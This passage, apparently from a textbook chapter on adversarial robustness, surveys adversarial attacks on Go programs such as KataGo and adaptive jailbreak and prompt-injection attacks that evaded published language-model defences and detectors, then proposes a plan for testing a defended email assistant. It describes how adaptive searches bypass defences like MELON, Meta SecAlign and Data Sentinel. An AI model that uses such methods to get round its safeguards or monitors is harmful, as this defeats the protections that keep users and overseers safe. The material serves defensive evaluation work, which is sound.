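| Practice positions (December 2023) | A new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions (May 2024) | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
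| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

A good cross-play table can't replace a test with a fresh attacker. In the nine-round experiment, which is the closest to co-training, later attackers and defenders usually beat all opponents from earlier rounds, which looks like lasting improvement in a cross-play table. But the separately trained attacker, which had never met the first eight defenders, won 81% of games against the last one at 512 positions per move. It had used less than 5% as much computing power as that defender.

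The training gave the defender some protection. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions, whereas the original ring attacker had won about 97% against an undefended KataGo searching the same number. But the last attacker in the series, which used more computing power (26% of the defender's total), won 42% of games even against a defender that searched 16 times as many positions.

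Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People can easily learn to defend against all of them, but the defenders learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because playing an opponent with the same strengths and habits does little to make a program explore unusual positions. They also found that training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders, which limited how many attacks the defenders could practise on.

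They chose Go partly because it should favour the defender. An attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and resisting attacks needn't make a program worse at ordinary games. Language models face far more varied attacks, but they can often refuse a suspicious request, while a Go program has to keep playing. The win rates in Go therefore don't predict how often attacks on a chatbot would succeed.

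Training against a varied population of opponents may help, but it hasn't solved the problem. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) tested such methods, including policy-space response oracles, in the video game *Street Fighter*. Most of the resulting players were harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, but a new attacker learned to beat each of them more than half the time, so none had reached an equilibrium. A win rate slightly above half would still be a much smaller failure than those in Go.

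### Adaptive attacks on language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence, using reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites attacks, gradient-based optimisation, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

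Two of the defences try to keep the model focused on the user's task by marking the trusted text or repeating the user's request. Fixed benchmark attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Meta SecAlign completed harmless tasks almost as well as the original model in the tests described earlier, but the attack success rate against it rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. The search also evaded three of four detectors more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time.

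Some attacks were stronger when the attacker knew how the defence worked. MELON runs an agent a second time with a different request. If the agent takes the same actions, this suggests that the content it read has hijacked it. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about this check and 95% with full information.

These results don't show that co-training fails, because the three of the 12 defences that trained on attacks used ones from set rules and optimisation procedures, not from an attacker learning alongside the defender. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, only training that keeps optimising attacks against the current model has given meaningful robustness. This is an argument for co-training, though the robustness held only against the kinds of attack used in training. Data Sentinel, the closest of the 12 to co-training, is a detector trained to withstand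 worst-case attacks, and the reinforcement-learning attacker bypassed it in every case.

The results also don't show how much effort it takes to beat the defences. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they warn against comparing success rates across defences. A detector that fails against their search may still stop casual attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively broke every scenario. Many people worked on the same scenarios, so a typical person did not necessarily do better than the search.

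*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive jailbreaks also defeated two more recent defences: Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and SafeHarbor, which looks up safety rules in a stored collection. The paper argues that a defence should keep learning after release, since attackers do. Each update would then need its own tests, because results for one version may not hold for the next.

### Hidden links between training and testing

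A test can make a defender look too strong if it reuses parts of the defender's training. Separate weights don't solve this:

| What training and testing share | Likely effect on measured robustness | Do separate weights remove the link? |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | Too high, because the defender has practised against its methods | No, it is still the same opponent |
| The base model | Usually too high, because both agents may overlook the same attacks | No, both agents still have a common origin |
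| The judge | Usually too high, because the defender has learned what this judge accepts | No, the same judge can still make the same mistakes |
| The seed prompts (requests that the attacker rewrites) | Too high, because the defender may recognise the requests | No, the requests are still familiar |
| Test results used to choose settings or versions | Too high, because the developer keeps whatever happened to score best | No, this depends on the developer's choices |

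Separate weights do help in one respect, because training the defender then leaves the attacker unchanged.

A common origin may also help the attacker find the defender's weaknesses. An attacker from another model family helps reveal blind spots that the two agents share, but different models can have some of the same weaknesses. The ring attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Wang and colleagues also report that a Go expert on their team learned the attack from game records and used it to beat several programs.

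*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests the effect of separate weights more directly. In its experiments, an attacker removes some of the moves available to agents trained by self-play. Agents with separate networks still did very badly in a small version of poker, so shared weights didn't cause the weakness.

Attackers can exploit a judge's mistakes just as defenders can, so a shared judge can also make the defender look worse than it is. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

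New attackers may also be too similar to the training attackers to test the defender well. *PoolFlip* (2025) trains a defender in a game where two sides compete for control of a resource. The training attackers had a timing setting of 4. The defender did best against new attackers whose setting was a multiple of 4, such as 8, and less well against a setting of 6. Testing it only against settings of 8 and 16 would have made it seem more adaptable than it was.

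The bias from tuning on the test is easy to underestimate. Suppose a developer has ten saved defenders, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and tests each on 200 attacks. The measured rates will typically vary by about two percentage points. If the errors are independent, the lowest measured rate will be about 7% on average, even though that defender is no better than the others.

### A test plan for an imagined defender

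Suppose a company has built an email assistant on a Qwen model. The company trained it against a Qwen attacker with separate weights and used one judge throughout. The training attacker now succeeds in 1% of tasks, and benchmark attacks in 3%. To test the claim made at the start of this section, the company could take these steps:

1. Freeze the whole defence, including its instructions and filters, and write down the claim before testing.
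2. Train a fresh attacker from another model family, such as Google's Gemma, against the frozen defence. Repeat the training from several random starting points, and have skilled people attack the assistant too.
3. Tell the attackers how the defence works and let them see the assistant's full replies, but still let them change only one email.
4. Allow 1,000 test queries per task, and record the success rate at smaller budgets as well. Report the computing power used to train the attacker separately.
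5. Use tasks and attack goals that played no part in training the assistant.
6. Score the results with a second judge from a different model family. Have people check every reported success and a random sample of the reported failures.
7. Run the same tasks without attacks, including some emails that contain harmless instructions.
8. Train an attacker in the same way against the original model. If it fails there too, the method is probably too weak to test the defence.

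The sample of failures matters because checking only the reported successes can't reveal attacks that the judge missed. If people read 100 randomly chosen failures and find that two were really successes, about 200 of every 10,000 reported failures are probably misclassified.

Human testers vary a lot in skill, so the company should report their experience and the hours they spent. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, skilled participants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. Developers have since made their models much more robust, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people are now able and willing to test them. A day of unsuccessful attempts by beginners would therefore be weak evidence that a defence works.

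Imagine that the company runs the plan on 200 tasks and gets these results:

| Measure | Original model | Trained defender |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks broken within 1 query | 35% | 4% |
| Tasks broken within 10 queries | 60% | 9% |
| Tasks broken within 100 queries | 81% | 19% |
| Tasks broken within 1,000 queries | 92% | 31% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97% | 95% |

The training clearly helped and did little harm to ordinary work, but the claim that attackers would succeed at most 5% of the time within 1,000 queries is false. The attacker succeeded 31% of the time. The 4% success rate for a single query, which the company might prefer to quote, matters only if real attackers can't practise on their own accounts.

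If the company now trains the assistant on the successful attacks, it will need another new attacker for the next test. Testing against the same attacker again would repeat the step in which KataGo beat the old attacker in all 1,000 games.

### Zero successes in 300 attempts

Suppose the assistant resists all 300 attacks in a test. If every attack has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

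$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that attacks of this kind succeed at most about 1% of the time.

The calculation fails for an adaptive attacker because the attempts are no longer independent and their chance of success changes. Suppose one of 10,000 possible phrasings always works and the rest never do. A test of 300 random phrasings would miss it 97% of the time. But if the assistant's replies let an attacker rule out half the remaining phrasings with each query, the attacker would find the right one in at most 14 queries and could then succeed on every attempt. GPT-Red used much the same method to find a secret PIN.

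KataGo is a real example. By the same formula, its zero losses in 1,000 games against the old attacker give an upper bound of about 0.3% on that attacker's win rate. The bound was reasonable for the old attacker but did not apply to the new one, which won every game.

To estimate the risk from new attackers, the company should count independently trained attackers instead of individual attempts. If three attackers all fail to reach a chosen success rate, the same formula gives an upper bound of $1 - 0.05^{1/3}$, or about 63%, on the chance that another attacker trained in the same way would reach it. Thousands more attempts by each attacker wouldn't lower this bound, and even a much lower bound wouldn't cover attackers that use a different method.
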